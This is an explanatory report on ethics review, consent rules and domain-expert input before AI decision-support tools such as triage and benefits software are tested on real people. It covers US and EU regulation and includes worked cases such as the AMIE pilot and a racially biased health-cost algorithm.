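# Ethics review and expert oversight before AI decision support is tested on people

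## What is a consequential test, and what is reviewed before one?

AI decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person or organisation makes about someone. Hospitals use it to help decide which patient a doctor sees first. Welfare agencies use it to select claims for checking, online platforms to find posts they may want to remove, employers to flag workers, and security teams to choose which computers to disconnect during an attack. Developers can try such a system on old records or invented cases without changing anyone's treatment or income. To learn what it does in real use, they have to test it on real people, some of whom may never have agreed to take part. Ethics review is an independent judgement, made before such a test, of whether its risks, benefits, fairness and consent arrangements are acceptable.

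A team from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reached the point of a consequential test in 2025 with AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In mock consultations with trained actors, AMIE had done about as well as primary care doctors, and in some respects better. But the actors weren't ill, so bad advice would not have harmed them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 100 adults with urgent care appointments typed their symptoms into AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor, who received the transcript.

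The hospital's research ethics committee, which reviews research on people and is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, approved the plan first, and patients gave written consent. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The team left out mental health complaints because its simulations had never covered them. A physician watched every chat over a video call, with four written criteria for stopping it, such as a risk of self-harm or advice that could injure the patient. After the first ten patients, recruitment paused while hospital staff read all the transcripts. The supervising physicians stopped no chats but spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to spell out when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

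This was a consequential test, meaning one in which the system's output can change what happens to a real person. AMIE made no decisions, but patients read its suggested diagnoses and could have acted on them, as could the doctors who opened the transcript.

### The stages of testing

Medicine has well-developed sequences for getting from a new model to routine use. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) bases its sequence on the phases of drug trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on choosing heart-rhythm drugs, gives a newer one with six steps. The details differ, but together the two sequences give roughly this order: past records, simulation, silent trial, supervised pilot, randomised trial, routine use.

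With past records, developers run the system on old cases and compare its answers with what people decided at the time. Nedos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, did this with seven language models and 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models gave the same urgency rating as the doctors 61.7% of the time, on a five-level scale. (The doctors' own ratings were the yardstick, so some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes.)

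A simulation uses invented or replayed cases, or simulated users, and affects no real person. Scores can look much better in this kind of test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 50 written cases to six newer models three times each, and 89% of the 900 answers named the right level of care. Four of the six models never missed an emergency, but two urologists found errors in 3.1% of the answers that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. The rise from 62% to 89% may partly reflect an easier test, since Cai and colleagues used three levels of care instead of five, covered only one specialty, and wrote their cases out fairly completely. Half the cases were emergencies, so sending everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies.

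In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions can't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* (2026) describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service ran a chest X-ray tool this way and reviewed the output afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals monitor clinical AI tools, notes the lack of formal guidance on silent trials.

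A pilot is limited real use, in which the output can affect decisions. AMIE was piloted under close supervision, first with ten patients and then with a hundred. The next step is a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the tool. Park and colleagues say the trial should compare decision-makers with the tool to decision-makers without it, because most of these tools are meant to help a person, not replace one. They suggest that it may be better to randomise clinics than individual patients, since a tool tends to change how a whole team works. Routine use follows, with monitoring, because both the software and the mix of patients can change.

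The supervised pilot is the first stage at which the system's output can hurt someone, for example by delaying treatment, because no doctor or patient reads the output in earlier stages. Those stages still carry some risk, since tests on past records and silent trials use real people's data, which can leak.

The sequence also assumes that the system stays the same from one stage to the next, and in practice it may not. Halfway through the AMIE study, the chatbot became too slow, and the team swapped its underlying model for a faster one. Brodeur and colleagues expected very little loss of quality, and they may well have been right, but about half the patients talked to a different system from the one the first ten had tried. Developers can also move through the stages very fast. The World Health Organization warns in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) that AI research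 can turn into a commercial product in as little as 12 months.

### Automation bias

Having a human make the final decision, which people often cite as a reason to start a pilot early, protects against the machine's errors only as often as the human catches them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement should have caught the error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes two forms: following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

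*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers' accuracy dropped sharply, from 82% to 46%. The product was fake and its error rate was high, so these figures don't apply directly to a working clinic.

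*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Explaining the advice doesn't reliably help, and sometimes it makes people trust a wrong answer more.

A silent trial can't detect any of this, because nobody sees the advice. Researchers can look for it in a simulation with real nurses or doctors, as Dratsch's team did, but only a pilot shows how people behave on a busy shift.

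### Where prior review comes from

The idea that evidence should come before experiments on people is older than computers in clinics. *The Nuremberg Code* dates from 1947, when American judges tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its first point calls the person's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Its third requires an experiment to be based on animal results and knowledge of the disease, so that "the anticipated results will justify the performance of the experiment". For decision support, the closest equivalent to animal results is evidence from past records, simulations and silent trials.

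Under the second point, an experiment on people should yield results that no other method can provide. Together with the point discussed above, this means that a team should do all the preliminary work it can, and then test on people only what this work can't settle. Point six limits the risk to what the importance of the problem justifies. Point ten obliges the scientist in charge to end the experiment if it looks likely to injure someone. The modern stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance for pausing or ending a test, developed from this obligation.

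The Code left the duty of care with the experimenter. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, also requires researchers to get approval for their plan from an independent research ethics committee before they begin. Under the 2024 text, the committee's members must be qualified to judge each type of research they review, which is hard for a hospital committee with no experience of language models. The Declaration's principles are meant for everyone involved in medical research, including people who aren't physicians. But it covers only medical research, so a benefits agency or an employer can reasonably conclude that it isn't addressed to them.

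*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote and the federal health department published in 1979, is broader because it covers behavioural research as well. It has three principles, each with a practical counterpart:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. In practice this leads to informed consent.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. In practice this leads to an assessment of risks and benefits.
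- Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. In practice this leads to scrutiny of how researchers choose their subjects.

On justice, the commissioners warned against picking people, including "welfare patients", simply because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate. That warning applies to a benefits agency that tests a fraud detector on its own claimants, because they are easy to reach and can hardly get benefits elsewhere.

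The commissioners also distinguished practice, which aims only to help the individual, from research, which aims at general knowledge. Any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. A new procedure isn't research just because it is new, but they wanted radically new ones to be studied in formal research early on. A lot of decision support is on the border between practice and research. A manager who switches on a new triage tool "to see how it goes" may think of this as running a clinic, and WHO notes that AI researchers may not realise that their own work counts as research on people. These principles are recommendations, and the law separately determines which tests must go to a committee.

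### Equipoise

A randomised trial assigns participants to options by chance, so if doctors already know that one option is better, those assigned to the other get worse care. The usual justification for randomising is equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* (Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) defines as genuine, rational uncertainty about which option is better.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that if each investigator had to have no preference between treatments, hardly any trial could start, and fewer still could finish. The standard therefore shifted to uncertainty in the expert community. A trial is acceptable while informed experts still reasonably disagree, even if the doctor running it suspects one treatment is better.

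The experts don't have to be evenly split, either. *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that 40% of experts favour. If those experts may ethically give it to all their patients, it can't be wrong to give it to some patients at random. Random assignment stops being ethical when not even a reasonable minority of experts would recommend one of the options. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (2026) argues that the concept is harder to apply to trials whose design changes as results come in, but it still works for an ordinary two-group trial.

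For decision support, the uncertainty has to be about whether nurses make better decisions with the model than without it, which is what a trial exists to test. A good simulation score may settle whether the model can classify written cases, but it leaves this open. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the most common threats to equipoise are reading too much into early data and assuming that new means better. Both are strong temptations for a team whose model has just beaten doctors on a written test.

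The case for AMIE's test rested on low risk and close supervision. It did not depend on equipoise, because the test had no comparison group and the chat was in addition to the ordinary appointment.

### Three questions that people confuse

"Is it safe?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one of them is often taken as a yes to all.

Accuracy is only part of how well the system performs. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for judging clinical AI, links usefulness to improving decisions without causing new harms, such as so many alerts that staff stop reading them. AMIE listed the eventual diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%, which are good results but don't show that any patient got better care.

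Whether the test is acceptable depends on consent, safeguards, and whether what could be learned is worth the risk. A silent trial can be acceptable even if the system is mediocre, and a pilot of an excellent system can be unacceptable if the people in it did not know they were taking part.

A committee that approves a pilot has not settled whether later use is acceptable, because the conditions may differ. No chats were stopped in the AMIE study, but a physician watched every conversation, and a clinic that adopted AMIE to save doctors' time would be unlikely to keep that arrangement. The participants also had to have English as their primary language and use a computer instead of a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Experts surveyed for *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026) agreed that evaluation should cover effects on patients, clinicians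 and health systems as well as the tool's performance.

### How the five settings differ

What counts as acceptable also depends on who a mistake hurts and whether anyone can correct it. In triage, the typical error is sending a sick person to too low a level of care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases, and it recommended too low a level of care for 52% of the emergencies.

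| Setting | Person affected | Typical error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | The patient, and others in the queue | Treating an emergency as routine | Only if someone notices in time |
| Benefits decisions | The claimant and their household | Flagging an honest claim and holding up payment | The agency can repay the money, but not reverse an eviction |
| Content moderation | The author, or the target of a post | Removing a legitimate post, or leaving up a threat | The platform can restore the post, often too late to matter; a threat has already reached its target |
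| Workplace monitoring | The worker | Marking someone as idle or dishonest on misread data | The employer can delete the flag; a lost job is much harder to give back |
| Cyber response | Everyone who relies on the computers | Cutting off a healthy machine, or missing an infected one | Staff can reconnect the machine; stolen data stay stolen |

In most rows, the decision is easy to reverse but its consequences are hard to undo, so much depends on how soon someone notices an error. A claimant whose payment stops will notice within weeks and can complain. A patient who is told it's fine to wait until tomorrow has no reason to suspect an error, so in triage someone else has to look for it.

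## Which tests must an ethics committee review, and which escape?

In the United States, whether an ethics committee must review a test of decision support depends mostly on a set of federal regulations called the Common Rule. It covers research on people that a federal department carries out, funds or regulates, if that department has adopted the rule. It usually does not cover a company that tests software on its own users with its own money, although many hospitals and universities voluntarily apply it to all their research.

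The text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A team can work through it by asking, in order, whether the test is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and, if not, whether the IRB will approve the plan.

### Research, human subjects and exemptions

Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", usually taken to mean knowledge useful beyond the place where the team gathered it. Testing and evaluation count if they have this aim, even inside a programme that provides a service. A few activities are excluded whatever their aim, including journalism, public health surveillance and operations that support national security. Each agency decides which of its operations support national security, so a government test of a cyber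 response tool could well be excluded.

A living person is a human subject if an investigator gets information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information, such as a medical record. Intervening includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, so if a pilot reorders a waiting room, the patients are subjects even if they never touch the software. The nurses are subjects too if the team studies how they respond to the software's advice. Even a silent trial has human subjects if it runs on identifiable records.

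Some research on people is exempt from most of the requirements. The exemption for secondary research covers the use of personal information that is public, that researchers record in a form that can't readily be traced to anyone, or that federal health privacy rules already govern. Many tests on past records qualify, and perhaps some silent trials. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" covers brief, harmless tasks, such as puzzles, with adults who agree beforehand. Asking nurses to rate invented cases would often fit. Neither exemption stretches to a pilot in which the output can change a patient's care. (Studies of public benefit programmes have an exemption of their own.)

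A project can also start without human subjects and add them later, for example when a team moves from simulation to a pilot. If the Common Rule covers the project, an IRB has to approve the change before the pilot starts.

### What the IRB weighs

An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can invite specialists to help, such as an emergency nurse who has used triage software, but they can't vote. If a study carries no more than minimal risk and its type is on an official list, the chair or one experienced member can approve it alone, but only the full board can reject a study.

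To approve a study, the IRB has to find that:

- the design keeps risks to subjects as low as sound research allows;
- the risks are reasonable given the possible benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the choice of subjects is fair;
- the researchers will obtain and document consent, unless the IRB has waived it;
- where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and includes monitoring of the data for safety.

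The study also needs extra safeguards if its subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure. The regulation lists economically disadvantaged people as one such group.

When the IRB weighs risks, it counts only those the research adds. If nurses already miss some emergencies, the IRB doesn't count that risk against a pilot of an AI triage tool, but it does count the risk that wrong advice from the tool will make them miss more.

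The IRB should also leave aside any "possible long-range effects" of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Suppose a triage pilot goes well, hundreds of hospitals buy the tool, and their nurses gradually lose the skill of judging urgency unaided. An IRB that follows this instruction would not consider any of this when assessing the pilot.

The limit sensibly stops board members from blocking a sound study because they dislike the policies its findings might support. But it makes the review lopsided, because the board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour and ignores harm from applying it. This leaves out a lot for decision support, since pilots are usually run to decide about wider use. The experts in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds), wanted evaluation to include effects on health systems,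 which is broader than what an IRB is supposed to consider. WHO wants researchers to consider their technology's effects on society, and expects policy-makers to deal with the broader consequences.

After approval, the IRB reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. Researchers need its agreement before changing anything, except to remove an immediate hazard. Replacing the underlying model, as the AMIE team did halfway through its study, is clearly a change that an IRB should review first.

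### Consent and its waiver

Researchers must tell people that they are being asked to join a study, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen, and what the foreseeable risks and benefits are. They must also explain the alternatives and say that there is no penalty for refusing. The required list doesn't mention AI, but people are entitled to whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, and that almost certainly includes the fact that a model will influence their place in the queue.

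An IRB can waive consent under the general rule if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the team could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. where the study uses identifiable information, the team could not practicably use a non-identifiable form instead;
4. the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. subjects will get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

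Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no more likely or serious than in daily life or routine examinations. Many silent trials could meet this standard, as long as the data are secure. A triage pilot would have more difficulty meeting it, because a patient the tool wrongly rates as routine could die waiting. The team can reduce the risk by letting the tool raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, though moving one patient up the queue makes someone else wait longer.

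The second condition matters most in trials that randomise whole clinics, the design that Park and colleagues suggested. Staff could ask each patient for consent, but a patient who refused would still wait in a queue ordered by the software. An IRB might accept that consent is impracticable and still refuse the waiver because the risk is more than minimal. The team would then have to change the design or drop the trial.

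Review doesn't guarantee that the committee examines consent closely. WHO describes a study of 25 adolescents aged 13 to 18 who were being treated for depression and related disorders. A company would use machine learning to analyse their voices for signs of illness. The committee discussed who would own the resulting tool, what would happen to the recordings and what the company could do with the results. WHO lists other questions the committee could have discussed, including how the researchers would protect consent in such a vulnerable group and whether the teenagers understood how the tool could diagnose depression.

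### The same pilot under different names

Suppose a hospital shows its triage nurses a model's urgency ratings for three months and tracks waiting times and missed emergencies. If the team wants to learn whether such tools help emergency departments in general, the project is research. The patients are human subjects, no exemption applies, and an IRB has to approve the plan and either require consent or waive it.

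Now suppose the managers only want to shorten waiting times at their own hospital. The software, nurses and patients are the same, but the project is quality improvement. Because it isn't meant to produce generalisable knowledge, the Common Rule doesn't apply, and the hospital can start when its managers are satisfied. If the software's maker runs the pilot to improve its product, people may call it product development, with much the same result.

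| Test | Likely treatment under the Common Rule, assuming federal funding unless stated |
|---|---|
| Past records that nobody can trace to a person | No human subjects, or exempt |
| Nurses rating invented cases | Usually exempt if the nurses agree beforehand |
| Silent trial on identifiable records | Sometimes exempt, otherwise IRB review |
| Pilot meant to inform other hospitals | IRB review, with consent or a waiver |
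| The same pilot, meant only to improve one hospital | Outside the rule |
| The same pilot, run by a company with its own money | Usually outside the rule, though device law may apply |

The distinction lets hospitals constantly change their forms, rotas and procedures without the delay of getting an IRB to approve every change. That is a good reason to exempt a new checklist from review, but a much weaker reason to exempt an untested model, because the risk to the patient comes from the model's errors and does not depend on what the team plans to do with the results. The distinction also puts the heavier burden on teams that want to share what they learn.

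An activity that meets the definition is research, whatever its managers call it. But the people who run a project are usually the first to decide whether it might be research, and if they think it isn't, the IRB may never hear about it.

WHO's own ethics committee defines research somewhat more broadly. Its definition covers systematic collection or analysis of data "with the intent to generate new knowledge", whether or not that knowledge is generalisable, and includes studies that expose people to a change in their environment. Under that wording, the managers would find it harder to argue that their three-month pilot wasn't research. But the committee reviews only projects that WHO supports.

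### What WHO's report covers

In its 2026 report, WHO says that developers should test health tools intended for direct use on people or to influence their behaviour, and that a research ethics committee should review tests with human participants. These tools clearly include those for triage and diagnosis.

Research on AI for health insurance, health financing and hospital administration may not involve human participants, so an ethics committee probably won't review it. WHO recognises that bias in these tools can still cause harm, and notes that no mechanism yet exists for the ethical oversight of this research. It is also hard to separate administrative tools from clinical ones. Software that ranks patients by how ill they seem is a clinical tool, and software that allocates beds looks administrative, but both can delay treatment.

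Product testing by companies is the other large gap. A company that collects people's reactions to an experimental health chatbot may see this as product improvement and never ask a committee whether it needs review. If it does ask, the committee may reply that it does not review quality control.

WHO cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of a product that reached hospitals too quickly. A large electronic health record company developed the tool internally and trained and tested it on its own patient records. After its release, independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company disputed these findings but later released a new version that changed the input data and the definition of when sepsis begins. Many US health systems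 had already used the original. An ethics committee might not have spotted the weakness in an application form, but it could have asked for a silent trial at a few unconnected hospitals, which probably would have revealed it.

### When decision support is a medical device

Some privately funded tests not covered by the Common Rule still need IRB approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for clinical investigations of medical devices, whoever funds them. Whether a company needs IRB approval to test a medical tool therefore depends largely on whether the software is legally a device.

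In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. In outline, it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, it must support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. The last criterion is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software, in wording quoted by another law firm, Hooper Lundy.

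A tool that reads chest X-rays therefore remains a device. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exclusion either, because its advice doesn't go through a professional. Software that suggests treatments to a doctor from written records may qualify.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency now intends to use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA won't enforce its device requirements in those cases, but it hasn't declared that the software isn't a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the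 change significant but "a bit confusing", since a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the criterion under the guidance.

It's uncertain how much this helps makers of triage software. The software typically gives each patient one urgency rating, but experienced nurses can reasonably disagree about ratings, so a maker may struggle to show that only one rating was appropriate.

The criterion about reliance has a different weakness. It covers what the maker intends and what the professional can check, but not how much the professional relies on the software in practice. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could examine every mammogram themselves, but wrong suggestions still sharply lowered their accuracy. Software can meet the criterion and still have the same effect on a busy ward.

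### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the rules for testing depend instead on the kind of system and whether it is already on the market, so a company cannot avoid them by calling its test "product development". The Act's *Article 60* lets providers, meaning the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, test "high-risk" systems in real-world conditions before selling them or putting them into service. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, decisions on public benefits and the monitoring of workers, but not content moderation as such. Article 60 does not cover a hospital's trial of a product already on sale, even if the product is new to its patients.

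The provider writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, population, location, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The Common Rule is stricter, since research that needs an IRB's approval can't begin until the IRB gives it.

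A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test. The provider must report serious incidents and then fix the problem, suspend the test or end it. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the provider is liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

Article 60 doesn't add a requirement for ethics review, but it leaves in place any that EU or national law already imposes. A provider could therefore have a regulator's approval for a benefits or workplace test that no ethics committee had reviewed.

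It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output effectively. Deleting a fraud flag doesn't undo a rent payment that someone missed because of it. A provider that took this condition seriously would therefore need someone to check the output before it affects anyone, with enough time to do so. In emergency triage, that person may have only minutes.

### Consent in Europe, and the new dates

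*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires people to give free and informed consent before the test. They must be told its purpose, its conditions and expected length, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. They also get a dated copy of their consent.

European rules have no equivalent of the general US waiver of consent. They make an exception only for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. A European trial that switched on a triage tool for a whole emergency department would need consent from every patient, or from a legal representative for those who couldn't give it.

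The Act's definition of a subject is ambiguous, which could weaken this protection. A subject is a person who "participates" in the test, and a provider might argue that only the nurse using the software does so. That reading fits poorly with the right to have outputs reversed, which is most useful to the patient, and with the European Commission's *Recital 141*, which gives the possible consequences of testing for individuals as the reason for the safeguards.

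The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended these rules from July 27, 2026. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in several groups of regulated products, including medical devices, but existing laws on testing those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states create their own testing frameworks for AI in other products, such as machinery and aircraft.

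The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61, so they have applied since August 2, 2026, but it did postpone the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until those provisions apply, a provider that wants to test a triage or benefits system on people could argue that its system isn't yet legally high-risk, so the conditions on testing don't bind it.

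## What should domain experts settle before a test begins?

A domain expert is someone with working knowledge of the setting, such as a triage nurse, benefits caseworker, content moderator or incident responder. An ethics committee can judge whether a plan's risks are acceptable, but it mostly has to trust the plan's account of how people do the work. If the developers have misunderstood how nurses decide which patients to see first, the committee probably won't notice. At least seven decisions need a domain expert's knowledge, and any that the team overlooks will be settled by default.

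| Decision | What an expert might ask |
|---|---|
| The exact use and users | Will nurses see the software's rating before or after they form their own? |
| What the system should predict | Is this what we care about, or just what is easy to measure? |
| What counts as a correct answer | Correct according to whom, and with how much information? |
| Which errors are worst | Which mistake can nobody undo? |
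| Which cases to exclude | Which people or problems has nobody tried it on? |
| Who can override it | Can the nurse on the night shift overrule it without asking a manager? |
| What happens when it fails | If it slows down or stops at 3 a.m., what do staff do instead? |

Experts can make some of these decisions with little more than a discussion. For example, the AMIE team decided beforehand to exclude mental health complaints. Other decisions require data as well as experience.

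### Who will use it, and on whom

The intended use determines which evidence is relevant. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors diagnose the disease with an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, so developers can check the software only on patients who had both tests. If a hospital runs it only on patients whose doctors have already ordered a scan, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it won't find patients nobody suspected of having the disease. To find them, the hospital would have to run it on everyone who has an ECG, and the disease is probably much rarer in that group.

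The chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose the software catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 30% of patients have the disease, 77% of the flags are right. If 5% have it, only 30% are. A cardiologist would know that doctors order scans for people they are already worried about, which makes disease more common among scanned patients, and could warn the team before it relied on the 77% figure.

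A silent trial can also reveal such problems, but later. Joshi and colleagues describe a tool for predicting kidney blockages in infants that did worse in its silent trial, partly because the babies' ages and the image format differed from those in the original data. They think comparing the two groups beforehand could have saved time.

### A health score with the wrong target

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and find those with the greatest needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

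The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Its maker treated cost as a stand-in for need, which seems reasonable, since sick people generally use more care. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The software looked fair when judged on cost but not when judged on health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because they had more trouble getting to appointments,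 trusted the health system less or got different treatment from doctors. A score that predicted costs accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An expert could have exposed this by asking whether equally sick patients cost the same. Researchers had known for at least two decades that they don't, and a nurse at a clinic in a poor neighbourhood would probably have known it too. The team could then have compared the number of chronic conditions in Black and White patients with equal scores. This comparison needs only past records, so the team could have made it before the software affected anyone.

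The expert also had to know the right field. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Actuaries know cost well, and they had no particular reason to question whether it was the right thing to predict.

Changing the target made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the software that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The maker confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced that bias by 84%.

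Human review had not fixed the problem. Doctors saw information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the sickest of them. Letting people override a system does little good if they don't know what it gets wrong.

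### Which errors are worst, and when to raise an alert

Experts also need to say which errors the test should look for. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 29 physicians to rate possible actions in 100 cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. The physicians considered both the harm of taking a bad action and the harm of leaving out a good one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems tested. A reviewer who checks only whether the advice given is wrong would miss most of these errors.

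An overall error rate can also hide which emergencies a system misses. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, OpenAI's health tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but underestimated the urgency of others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The next decision is how likely an emergency must be before the software raises an alert. Call the harm of a missed emergency M and the harm of a false alarm F, measured in the same units. If a patient has probability p of being an emergency, the expected harm of staying silent is p × M, and the expected harm of an alert is (1 − p) × F. An alert is therefore the better choice when

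p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%.

In this invented example, the software sorts 1,000 patients into four groups. Twenty patients each have a 60% chance of being an emergency, 80 have a 15% chance, 300 have a 3% chance and 600 have a 0.5% chance, for a total of 36 expected emergencies. The last three columns give the total harm, counting the harm of one false alarm as 1.

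| Alert if the risk is at least | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Harm if a miss is 5 times as bad | 20 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 8 | 128 | 488 | 2,408 |
| 15% | 12 | 76 | 136 | 316 | 1,276 |
| 3% | 3 | 367 | 382 | 427 | 667 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 964 | 964 | 964 | 964 |

The best threshold moves from 60% to 15% to 3% as misses become more serious, even though the software and the patients stay the same. Developers can't get the ratio from their data or from the AUROC, a common accuracy measure of how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it. Joshi and colleagues criticise such measures for being disconnected from what happens when someone acts on the prediction.

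The formula assumes that the predicted risks are accurate, that an alert leads to timely treatment and that every false alarm does equal harm. The last assumption is the weakest. The 300th false alarm of the week probably does more harm than the first, because by then nurses have stopped reading alerts. It would be sensible to ask nurses how many alerts they can handle per shift, and to check that the chosen threshold produces no more than that.

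The ratio also depends on whom the team asks. A benefits agency that thinks missing a fraudulent claim is three times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest one should flag any claim with more than a 25% chance of fraud. A claimant who has nearly lost a home because of a wrong flag may think wrongly flagging an honest claim is three times as bad as missing a fraudulent one, which gives a threshold of 75%.

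### How much experts disagree

Experts often disagree about what counts as a correct answer, though agreement can be very high when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians judged whether language models had given in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians who judged whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct had an average kappa of 0.61 in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), physicians gave matching scores 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task.

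The largest of these datasets comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

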